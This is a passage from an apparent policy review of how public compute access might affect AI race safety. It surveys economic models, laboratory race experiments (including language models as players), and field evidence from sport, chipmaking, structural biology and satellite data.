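With a larger grant of 10 free units each, the developers stop buying compute for safety and use all 10 free units for it instead. They also raise their capability work from about 6.1 units to 7.6, because the prize has value only if there is no disaster, and a safer race therefore makes winning worth more. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 81 to 86 percent, but it would have reached about 87 percent without the extra capability work.

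| Free safety compute for each developer | Safety work | Capability work | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 81% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 81% |
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 86% |

As long as the two developers are identical, extra capability work never cancels the whole safety benefit. If it did, they would be no safer than before and would have no reason to do the extra work. Risk compensation can be stronger in the draft by Stafford and colleagues, where states switch from one version of a technology to another and the overall danger can rise.

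The outcome is worse if developers are short of money, a case the model excludes. A small safety grant would then free a developer's own units for capability work, as with compute reserved for serving customers, and the condition on the grant would have no effect. If $\theta$ is above $\alpha/\beta$, two identical developers who are short of money would both become less safe. The condition has an effect only if the grant is larger than the amount of safety work they would have chosen anyway.

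The two kinds of work are also hard to tell apart. Jensen and colleagues note that a government can't control what developers do with compute once they have it, because compute serves both purposes. For example, research into making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. The condition would be easiest to enforce on grants to outside researchers who have no frontier model of their own. The model doesn't include such researchers, but their work wouldn't displace anyone's purchases, and its main risk would be that the racers respond to the added safety by going faster.

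### More firms, richer firms and a cautious public developer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of rivals rather than the gap between them. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

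If a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its part into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The danger again rises without any increase in the industry's total compute.

In the model, AGI also has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

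A simple calculation shows why a firm might race to build AGI even if winning has a negative expected payoff. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of one is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then $60-80=-20$. But a firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 80, and a firm with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose only 65, before counting what it spends. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race.

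Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number of firms, they can make AGI safer because developers have room for both kinds of work, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, whereas a public compute programme that brings in newcomers would add competitors. Helping an existing laggard and helping a newcomer could therefore have opposite effects on safety, even if both count as wider access.

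Nobody has estimated the critical number for the real industry, and theorists don't agree that more competitors are worse. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, finds that additional players make everyone less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity, the most reckless player determines which levels are possible, and the danger comes from having at least two competitors. Together, the two papers suggest some caution about any general rule on the number of competitors.

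#### A public developer that refuses to hurry

Public money could also pay for a competitor that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve matters in some environments. Such a developer offers a safer route to AGI, and private rivals may slow down because they face less pressure. A private firm that could credibly commit to moving slowly would also lead its competitors to slow down.

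The older model by Armstrong and colleagues helps to show when this might work, though they don't consider this case. If two equally capable private teams race, both abandon safety altogether. But if one of them is instead a public team that everyone knows will never accept less than complete safety, the private team can win by giving up only a tiny amount of safety. The chance of disaster then falls almost to zero, even if the public team loses.

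But if a second private team is close to the first, those two will race each other regardless of the public team's restraint. In this model, a cautious newcomer is therefore much less useful than a cautious team that replaces or absorbs the runner-up. Governments may also find the promise hard to keep, because a project that ministers have promoted as a way to lead the world in AI will be under pressure to hurry as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

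### How the models compare on levelling

The table shows what each model implies for a programme that makes developers more equal. It leaves out the effects of free safety compute and the cautious public developer because neither requires equality.

| Model | Levelling raises the danger when | Levelling can lower the danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | it cuts the leader's margin over the runner-up | it also reduces enmity |
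| Emery-Xu and colleagues | small leads still decide the race | it also makes leads much less decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | the laggard would otherwise have waited | the laggard is hostile, fairly capable and about to gamble |
| Jensen and colleagues | greater performance makes safety much harder | the trade-off is mild and every developer can cause a disaster |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | it adds firms, or enriches many of them | it enriches a few existing firms |

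Most models in the table count against levelling unless something else changes with it. This support is weaker than it looks because the models are closely related, so one wrong shared assumption would invalidate several of them. Trager is an author of three, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues turns into Armstrong's when decisiveness is very high. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the 2026 model as an enriched version of Armstrong's.

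Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and can quit at any time. A stronger rival still gives a firm at least as much reason to keep scaling up, which is another argument against equalising access to compute. But if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, whereas if they find out very slowly, they may race until disaster. A government that supplied both firms' compute could see when either stopped using it. Passing that news on quickly wouldn't necessarily help, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

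The disagreement about hostile laggards matters most for the two races that public compute is supposed to affect, one between companies in the same country and the other between rival powers. Companies may dislike losing to each other without regarding it as a calamity. If so, a domestic laggard is more likely to wait than to gamble, and every model that considers how close the competitors are gives some reason to worry about helping it catch up. Rival powers may be hostile enough for the argument by Stafford and colleagues to apply. If they are, helping a foreign adversary catch up is the use of public compute most likely to make AI safer, but it is also the one governments are least likely to fund.

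## Laboratory experiments on unequal rivals and unsafe choices

The models of AI races differ on whether a developer that falls behind will wait, give up or gamble. In an experiment, researchers can put people in that position under rules everyone knows and record what they choose.

### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The company that had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they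 tied. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the experimental group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

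A lead of half a step was enough to win the race. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and faces only a 10 percent risk, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The switch raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points and leaves the rival with less than 9. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, but each expects 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and only 7 when it is 90 percent.

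The researchers preregistered two main predictions: players would choose Unsafe less often at a 90 percent maximum than at 60 percent, and their taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would influence how often they chose it. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambling didn't predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant. The new group played later and was 69 percent South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

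So people responded little to the size of the risk, much less than theory would suggest. In the paper's model, players imitate successful strategies. When imitation closely follows earnings, the model predicts mostly Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent and mostly Safe play at 90 percent. To fit what people did, the researchers had to make imitation depend so weakly on earnings that a player would copy a strategy earning 20 points more only 55 percent of the time.

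### What players did when ahead or behind

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Such exploratory findings need more caution than results that test registered predictions, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern in players' choices was a tendency to follow their rival's last move. In the simplest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In a fuller regression, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.8 for a player who was roughly level and had just played Safe. The figure was only 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent imitation may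 therefore reflect pairs that were reckless from the start.

The effect of being ahead or behind is harder to interpret. In the simplest regression, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But choosing Unsafe also puts players ahead, so comparing leaders with laggards partly compares reckless people with careful ones.

The fuller regression therefore lets the effect of a lead depend on what both players did in the previous round. It does this with interaction terms, which multiply the lead by indicators of those choices. Let $a$ be 1 if the player just chose Unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for the rival. Each extra step of lead then changes the logarithm of the odds of choosing Unsafe by

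$$-0.296+0.466\,a+0.218\,b-0.183\,ab$$

The table converts this into changes in the odds themselves.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead is thus associated with more careful play among players who have just played Safe, but with more reckless play among those who have just played Unsafe. The paper tests only the first row for significance. The other three rows are sums of several estimates.

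Even the first row is significant only when the regression includes the player's first-round choice. The estimate is then −0.296, with a standard error of 0.149, which puts it 1.99 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Without the first-round choice, the estimate is −0.238, or 1.59 standard errors from zero. The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error. They probably differ because people who opened with Unsafe tended both to get ahead and to choose Unsafe again, which hides some of the calming effect of a lead when the regression leaves out the first-round choice.

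The game's rules may also have produced part of the pattern. Because losers couldn't suffer the setback, a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 points more per round. A real developer in second place can still cause a disaster that harms itself, so it has a reason to be cautious that these players lacked.

#### What the pattern would mean for levelling

Suppose two level players have just played Safe and would each choose Unsafe half the time in the next round. If one were two steps ahead instead, the regression implies that the leader would choose Unsafe 36 percent of the time and the laggard 64 percent. Levelling the players would therefore make the laggard less likely to choose Unsafe and the leader more likely, leaving the average at 50 percent.

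How levelling affects the danger depends on whose choices matter. If only the winner can cause a disaster, as in this game, levelling increases the danger because the likely winner becomes more reckless. If every developer's choices matter equally, levelling makes little difference. But if the leader has just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest a smaller lead would make the leader more careful.

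This evidence is all indirect because the experiment did not vary equality between players. Everyone started in the same position, and a player could get two steps ahead only by choosing Unsafe in four more rounds than the rival. Public compute, by contrast, could change a developer's position without anyone taking a risk.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models, each playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

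GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, the closest rate to people's, but it hardly reacted to its opponent. In a statistical model that predicts each choice from the state of the game, the opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It carried 51 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, yet that model chose Unsafe only 22 percent of the time. People also varied more in how they played. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

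The researchers also ran races with three to five players, which bear on whether newcomers make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The results show no steady trend, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, much as the falling-behind account predicts. But when the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in the lead because of it.

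Language models may also not understand the game well. The researchers tested an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Changing the instructions to make the executive very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone who used such players to forecast the effects of a compute policy could get almost any answer by choosing the model and the wording.

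### Experiments that made rivals more or less equal

Economists have varied the gap between rivals in many simpler contests, where players spend money or effort to win a prize and make no safety choices. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) survey this work in *Experimental Research on Contests* and find that a wide gap discourages the weaker player more than the stronger one. In the cost model, by contrast, a price gap cuts both sides' spending equally. If real developers behave more like the people in these experiments, a discount for the laggard would mostly increase the laggard's effort and would speed up the leader less than the model predicts.

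The same survey reports that measures to help weaker contestants usually raise effort or participation. For example, Calsamiglia and others found that giving disadvantaged children extra training before a contest among schoolchildren improved overall performance. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, list evidence for the discouragement effect from all three standard kinds of contest, including Fonseca's 2009 experiment with raffle-like contests.

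There are exceptions. In *Not all Group Members are created Equal* (Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues, 2018), groups of three competed for a prize in a raffle-like contest. Some groups had three members of medium ability, and others had one weak, one medium and one strong member, with the same average ability. In theory, only the strongest member of each group should make an effort, so a contest between a mixed group and a uniform one is unequal and should draw less effort. But both kinds of group tried harder against each other than against a group like their own.

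Part of the explanation may be that the two groups had the same average ability, so neither was clearly behind. Fallucchi and colleagues mention another experiment, by Brookins and others, in which groups with equal average ability tried harder than groups with unequal averages, as the discouragement effect predicts. Two companies or countries can also differ greatly in their makeup without one being far behind, and in that case levelling may have no discouragement to remove.

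*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz, 2018) tested something closer to a technology race. Players ran imaginary firms and paid for research that could move a firm's technology up one step. The researchers increased competition by cutting the profits of firms with equal technology. Those firms then invested more, because getting ahead let them escape the low profits. Firms that were behind invested less, mainly when the game was short, because catching up would only have put them in a tougher contest. Helping a firm catch up would therefore intensify a race most in markets where equal rivals earn little.

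#### Equality and the chance of a settlement

Equality may also affect whether rivals compete at all. In the raffle with a prize of 100, two developers who each pay 1 per unit of compute expect a profit of 25. If they could toss a fair coin for the prize instead, each would expect 50, so both should agree to it. If the laggard pays 4 and the leader still pays 1, the leader expects 64 from competing and should refuse. The leader should accept the coin toss only if the laggard's price is less than about 2.4 times its own.

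Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested this idea in *When Parity Promotes Peace*. Before spending anything on fighting for a prize, players could agree to let a random draw decide who won it. This option reduced conflict between players of similar strength, as theory predicts. It also reduced conflict between very unequal players, some of whom settled even when the stronger side should have preferred to fight.

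This is one of the better arguments that equal access could calm a race. Making rivals more equal may lead them to compete harder if they compete, but it can also make them more willing to agree not to. However, the argument depends on the agreement holding. In the laboratory, the researchers enforced the result of the draw, whereas two AI developers that agreed to slow down would each have to trust the other or find a way to check that it was complying.

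### Sharing the prize

Making a lead count for less is another way a government might try to calm a race, but it can backfire when rivals are unequal and free to stay out, as Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) show in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*.

Their 69 main participants added sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. In each of six periods, they could earn 40 cents per correct answer or enter a four-person contest with a 20-dollar prize. In three periods the best performer took the whole prize, and in the other three the contestants shared it in proportion to their correct answers. Participants competed against the recorded scores of earlier players, so the researchers could choose how strong each person's rivals were. The table shows how many people entered.

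| Rivals | Winner takes all | Shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one outstanding player | 7% | 51% |

The discouragement effect is strongest in the winner-take-all column, where almost everyone facing an outstanding rival stayed out. Sharing the prize led many of them to enter without deterring the strongest players. The shared prize drew 129 entries, compared with 85 for the single prize, and contestants gave 40 percent more correct answers in total when the prize was shared.

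Lower decisiveness therefore increased effort in the contest, as theory allows when rivals are unequal. But total output, including the answers of people who chose the fixed rate, was only 2.5 percent higher with the shared prize. Sharing mainly drew people away from the fixed rate and into the contest. Similarly, an AI company could move chips from serving customers to training a more capable model, which would increase its effort in the race without changing its total use of compute.

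The strength of their rivals affected whether people entered the competition, but not how well they performed once they had. That may be partly because the task was adding numbers, which people can't do much faster just by trying harder, whereas a developer with money can buy more compute.

Entrants were also too optimistic. In 36 percent of cases they could have expected to earn more by taking the fixed rate, while only 8.5 percent of those who stayed out should have entered. If founders of AI companies are similarly overconfident, cheap public compute may draw in more newcomers than expected profit would predict.

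The 2020 experiment reached the opposite result under different conditions. Cason and colleagues had 144 students compete in pairs, with equal costs and no option to stay out. Each student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, and the computer multiplied it by a random number to get a performance score. The researchers varied the rule for awarding the prize and the amount of luck. The table gives average effort.

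| How performance earned the prize | Less luck | More luck |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance won | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Raffle, with chances in proportion to performance | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| Prize shared in proportion to performance | 45.2 | 42.4 |

In this experiment, players tried less when luck weakened the link between effort and reward, although the drop for the shared prize was small and only marginally significant. When the best performance won, extra luck cut effort by 18 percent, compared with the 29 percent that theory predicts. This suggests that a rule that makes a lead less valuable should reduce effort among close rivals already committed to racing, though by less than theory predicts. The same rule may bring more developers into the race if they are unequal and still deciding whether to compete.

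Players put in 8 to 12 percent less effort when they shared the prize than in the raffle, even though the predicted effort is the same because a unit of effort is worth the same on average in both. Some players seem to have wanted the victory itself. When Cason and colleagues offered a contest for a prize worth nothing, 58 percent of the students still made a costly effort to win it. AI developers may also care about being first for its own sake, and a subsidy that changes only the price of compute would not remove that motive.

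### From small prizes to companies and states

The prize in the AI race experiment was worth 2 pounds. People may treat a 90 percent risk of losing 2 pounds as part of the game, so their indifference to it is poor evidence of how a company would act if it could lose its entire business. Companies also have more time and better advice than someone playing online for 20 minutes. However, participants could harm only themselves. Much of the harm from a real AI disaster would fall on people other than the developer, which gives developers less reason to be careful than participants had.

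Short games also leave out how a lead grows. In the experiment, moving ahead did not make the next step easier, whereas a better AI model brings in revenue that pays for more compute. Gaps between players therefore stayed small, and few can have been hopelessly behind. If large gaps discourage laggards most, these short races probably understate how much a developer with little compute would reduce its effort, and so how much a large grant could change its behaviour.

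Players could also see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. AI companies can see when a rival releases a model but often can't tell how much safety work it skipped. They may react to rumours and suspicion instead, and a company that wrongly believes its rival is skipping safety work could start skipping it too. The experiment doesn't show how common this would be, but it gives a reason to think that what rivals know about each other's safety work matters, as does how much compute they have.

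Experiments like these are best at testing whether people respond to a change in the rules, and in which direction. They are much less useful for estimating how large the response would be among companies, and even less useful for states. A participant who lost the race missed out on a 2-pound prize, while a government may see losing to an enemy as a threat to its survival. The hostile laggard described by Stafford and colleagues gambles because it finds losing almost as bad as a disaster, and an experiment with such a small prize can't put anyone in that position.

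## Evidence from firms, science and sport

Professional athletes, chipmakers and scientists compete for far more than a 2-pound prize, and many prepare for years. But outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely choose who competes against whom. To test whether a closer rival makes people try harder, most field studies use an event, such as a random draw or a change in the law, that altered the competition for reasons unrelated to the competitors' effort.

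### Favourites and underdogs in sport

The best-known field study of the discouragement effect, economist Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods when he dominated the sport. According to the abstract in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, highly skilled players took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods played, while less skilled players scored about the same. The effect grew during his winning streaks and disappeared during his slumps, which suggests that rivals were reacting to their chances of beating him.

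A four-round tournament usually takes a professional about 280 strokes, so 0.8 strokes is only about 0.3 percent. Brown calculated that it was still worth an extra 6 million dollars to Woods, according to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* reports that Brown found no sign that rivals took more risks to catch him, and she concluded that they didn't try as hard. If she is right, golfers who fall behind give up more often than they take more risks.

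The result has not held up well. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the test in men's golf and extended it to women's golf and men's and women's alpine skiing, each with its own dominant athlete. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's, but they couldn't rule out an effect of zero, and they found no robust effect in the other three. They also cite a 2014 comment by Connolly and Rendleman, who found that Brown's result did not hold when they added missing tournaments or when they accounted for conditions that affect everyone in the same tournament.

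Studies of other sports have found effects in both directions. Drugov and Ryvkin cite a study of chess that found a negative effect like Brown's, and studies of sprinting, track and field, and swimming in which a star made rivals perform better. One possible reason is that sprinters and swimmers race side by side. Babington and colleagues excluded such sports because athletes who can see each other may react to each other during the race, whereas a skier goes down the course alone. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can't watch a rival's training run but can study its released models. A strong leader may both discourage them and show them what is possible.

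Prizes for runners-up also affect how hard weaker competitors try. Babington and colleagues review a model by Szymanski and Valletti in which a star becomes so dominant that the weaker players in effect compete only for second prize, but still try if that prize is worth having. Several companies can sell AI models at once, so a laggard with no hope of coming first may keep buying compute for the same reason.

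#### The darts study

A study of darts has a cleaner design. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 one-on-one professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. The draw pairs higher-ranked players with lower-ranked opponents at random, so whether a player faces someone close in ability depends on chance. Brox and Goller measured each player's average score per three darts over the first nine darts of a game, when players aim for as many points as possible and can't interfere with each other.

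The favourite's past average was typically 5.5 percent higher than the underdog's. Underdogs scored roughly 98 points on average and favourites roughly 102. When the gap in past averages was one standard deviation wider (about 5 percentage points), the underdog scored about 0.75 points less and the favourite about 0.26 points more. Under the cost model from contest theory, a wider gap should have made both try less.

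If these figures are treated as evidence on levelling, closing a gap of this size would raise the two players' combined score by about half a point but slightly lower the favourite's. If AI worked the same way, equal access would raise total effort but slightly reduce the leader's, so the two measures of racing would move in opposite directions. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites choke under the pressure of a close match, or dread losing to somebody much weaker. Neither explanation applies especially well to a company with months to plan. A darts player also can't buy a higher score, so the study is better evidence about concentration than about how much a rich competitor would spend.

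Darts also has a head start, because whoever throws first is more likely to win. Players earn the first throw by landing a dart closest to the centre, so Brox and Goller adjusted for ability, experience and other differences. Underdogs who threw first performed better, especially against much stronger opponents, and favourites performed no worse. In the raffle model, by contrast, a head start replaces the recipient's own effort. Free compute might therefore encourage a laggard more than the raffle model predicts, though a darts player, unlike an AI developer, saves no money by easing off.

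### When firms have close rivals

For firms, economists have better data on innovation than on effort. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each industry's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated thinner profit margins as a sign of stronger competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further, a pattern economists call the inverted U.

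Patenting peaked where profits averaged about 5 percent of sales. The coefficients in the preferred regression imply about 36 percent less patenting than at the peak when the profit margin is 10 percent, and about 31 percent less when it is 1 percent.

Successful innovation can itself reduce competition, which would distort these figures. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatisations of the Thatcher era, the European single market, and orders from Britain's competition authority. These reached different industries at different times, and the curve kept nearly the same shape. The evidence is weaker for research effort than for patents. The curve also appeared when they used research spending instead, but British firms did not have to report that spending before 1990, so the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically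 significant.

#### Level and unlevel industries

Aghion and colleagues explain the curve with a model in which each industry has two firms. In a level industry both have the same technology, and in an unlevel one the leader is a single step ahead. If $n_0$ is the research rate of each level firm and $n_{-1}$ is the laggard's rate, then

$$n_0=\sqrt{h^2+2\Delta\pi}-h \qquad\qquad n_{-1}=\sqrt{h^2+n_0^2+2\pi}-h-n_0$$

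Here $\pi$ is the leader's profit and $h$ is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. $\Delta$ measures competition between level firms. It runs from 0.5, where they collude and each earns half the leader's profit, to 1, where they undercut each other until neither earns anything. With $\pi=0.5$ and $h=0.3$, the research rates are as follows.

| | Weak competition ($\Delta=0.5$) | Fierce competition ($\Delta=1$) |
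|---|---|---|
| Each firm in a level industry | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Laggard in an unlevel industry | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Leader in an unlevel industry | 0 | 0 |

Fierce competition makes firms with equal technology work harder to innovate and makes a laggard work less, as in the laboratory experiment on research investment. The leader doesn't try to extend its lead because the model assumes that the laggard would immediately copy the leader's old technology. The inverted U arises because firms are level most of the time in industries with weak competition, where more competition increases innovation, while one firm is ahead most of the time in industries with fierce competition, where more competition reduces it.

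The curve describes price competition, but public compute would change how evenly matched an industry's firms are. A grant that lets the laggard catch up moves the industry from the bottom two rows of the table to the top one. This raises the two firms' combined research rate from 0.38 to 0.94 under weak competition, and from 0.24 to 1.49 under fierce competition. That fits the British data, in which industries whose firms were close in productivity patented more at every level of competition.

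That part of the evidence is weaker, because no outside event made some industries more level than others. The effect might also fade. In the model, level firms under fierce competition don't stay level for long, because one of them soon innovates and takes the lead. Consistent with this, productivity gaps are wider in more competitive industries. A single grant of compute to an AI laggard might intensify the race only until someone got ahead again.

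#### Intel and AMD

Evidence from the personal computer chip market from 1993 to 2004 supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of the processors, with Intel usually ahead. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) used prices, sales, chip speeds and research spending to estimate what buyers wanted and how efficiently each firm innovated. It also simulated the market with a different rival or none. The innovation rate is the chance that the best available chip improves by one step in a quarter.

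| Market | Innovation rate |
|---|---|
| Intel alone | 0.624 |
| Intel and AMD as they were | 0.599 |
| Intel and a rival just as strong | 0.501 |

An equal rival would have slowed progress at the frontier by about 16 percent. Removing AMD would have sped it up by about 4 percent and raised the industry's research spending from $830 million to $1.67 billion a quarter.

Competition from AMD reduced Intel's incentive to improve its chips, mainly by lowering prices. Chips last for years, so Intel had to keep improving them to persuade people to upgrade. Without AMD, it could have charged about 50 percent more for the improved chips. An equally strong rival would have started a price war, leaving both firms with less to gain from a better chip.

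Contest models leave this out because they hold the prize fixed. In the cost model, with a prize of 100, cutting the laggard's compute price from 4 to 1 raises the leader's effort from 16 units to 25. If closer competition also shrank the prize to 64, the leader's effort would stay at 16, and if the prize shrank to 40, total effort would stay at its original 20. Public compute that helped a laggard sell good models cheaply could slow the race by shrinking the prize.

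But the result depends on the market. Goettler and Gordon find that two firms innovate faster than one when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when many people are buying for the first time. AI has many new customers, and companies that use it for difficult work may well pay more for a better model. Intel also competed with the chips it had already sold, whereas an AI company that rents out access to its models can withdraw the old ones. The estimate also depends on the economic model used to produce it, because nobody has observed the market without AMD.

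Goettler and Gordon also studied the spread of knowledge between firms. In a simulation without it, the leader tries hardest when its rival is one step behind, and a laggard seven steps behind gives up. With the amount of copying they estimated for the real industry, the leader makes less effort as the laggard catches up, because losing the lead is only temporary. Sorokin and Matros call this case empowerment. Intel and AMD licensed much of each other's technology. Leading AI companies have no comparable arrangement, though staff and ideas move between them.

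### Racing and quality in science

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether a race makes people careless, which patents and chip speeds don't show. They studied structural biology, where teams compete to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Scientists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores.

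Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein in advance, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would get. They called this its potential. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th:

- The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams.
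- Teams finished them more than two months sooner.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for complexity made little difference. For a better check, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to map a wide range of proteins. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. The groups have less reason to race, and the quality of their work fell less as potential rose. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

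This is the closest field evidence for the fear that AI developers will skip safety work when rivals are near. But it concerns the number of rivals more than how equal they are, because important proteins attract more teams, and those teams usually can't see who is ahead. So it supports the worry about newcomers more strongly than the worry about a laggard catching up. The government-funded groups also show that public money doesn't have to speed up a race if the people who receive it have a different job to do.

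Scientists in these races hurried even though losing reduced their rewards only modestly. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, or about 79 for every 100. A rule that let AI laggards share in the rewards might therefore leave much of the haste in place.

Hill and Stein find that later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. They estimate that this repeated work has cost between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars since 1971. Developers can also repair many faults in an AI system, but not after a catastrophe.

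### What newcomers did with cheaper satellite images

Wider access might instead spread people across different problems. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied Landsat, the American satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 a private operator charged 4,400 dollars per image and banned sharing. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to 2,500 dollars and let scientists share images freely. A typical study of environmental change needed at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from 26,400 dollars to 15,000 even without sharing.

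To isolate the effect of cheaper access, Nagaraj and colleagues compared places that had many good images by 1985 with places that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should matter more where there were more images to buy. After 1995, research on well-covered places grew much faster. The estimates imply three times as many articles and six times as many highly cited ones, relative to poorly covered places. So the extra research included influential work, not just second-rate work by people who previously couldn't afford the images.

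Much of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers covered 3,982 places that Landsat studies had not examined before, compared with 1,965 for papers involving established users. Newcomers' abstracts also introduced more new words, averaging 2.49 each against 1.73. One of their new topics was a disease spread by freshwater snails in China. Unlike the estimates of total output, these comparisons are descriptive, so something other than access may explain part of the difference.

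In contest models, a newcomer competes for the same prize as everyone else. Most Landsat newcomers were probably not competing with established users, since they studied different places, often near home. Giving academics small amounts of compute may similarly lead to more research on more topics, with little change at the frontier. A programme large enough to train frontier models would look more like the protein races, because most of its users would be pursuing the same goal.

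Compute also differs from satellite images in that two people can't use the same hour of chip time. Any number of scientists can copy an image, but each newcomer to a shared cluster lengthens the queue. The reform also cut the price and lifted the ban on sharing at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the lower price.

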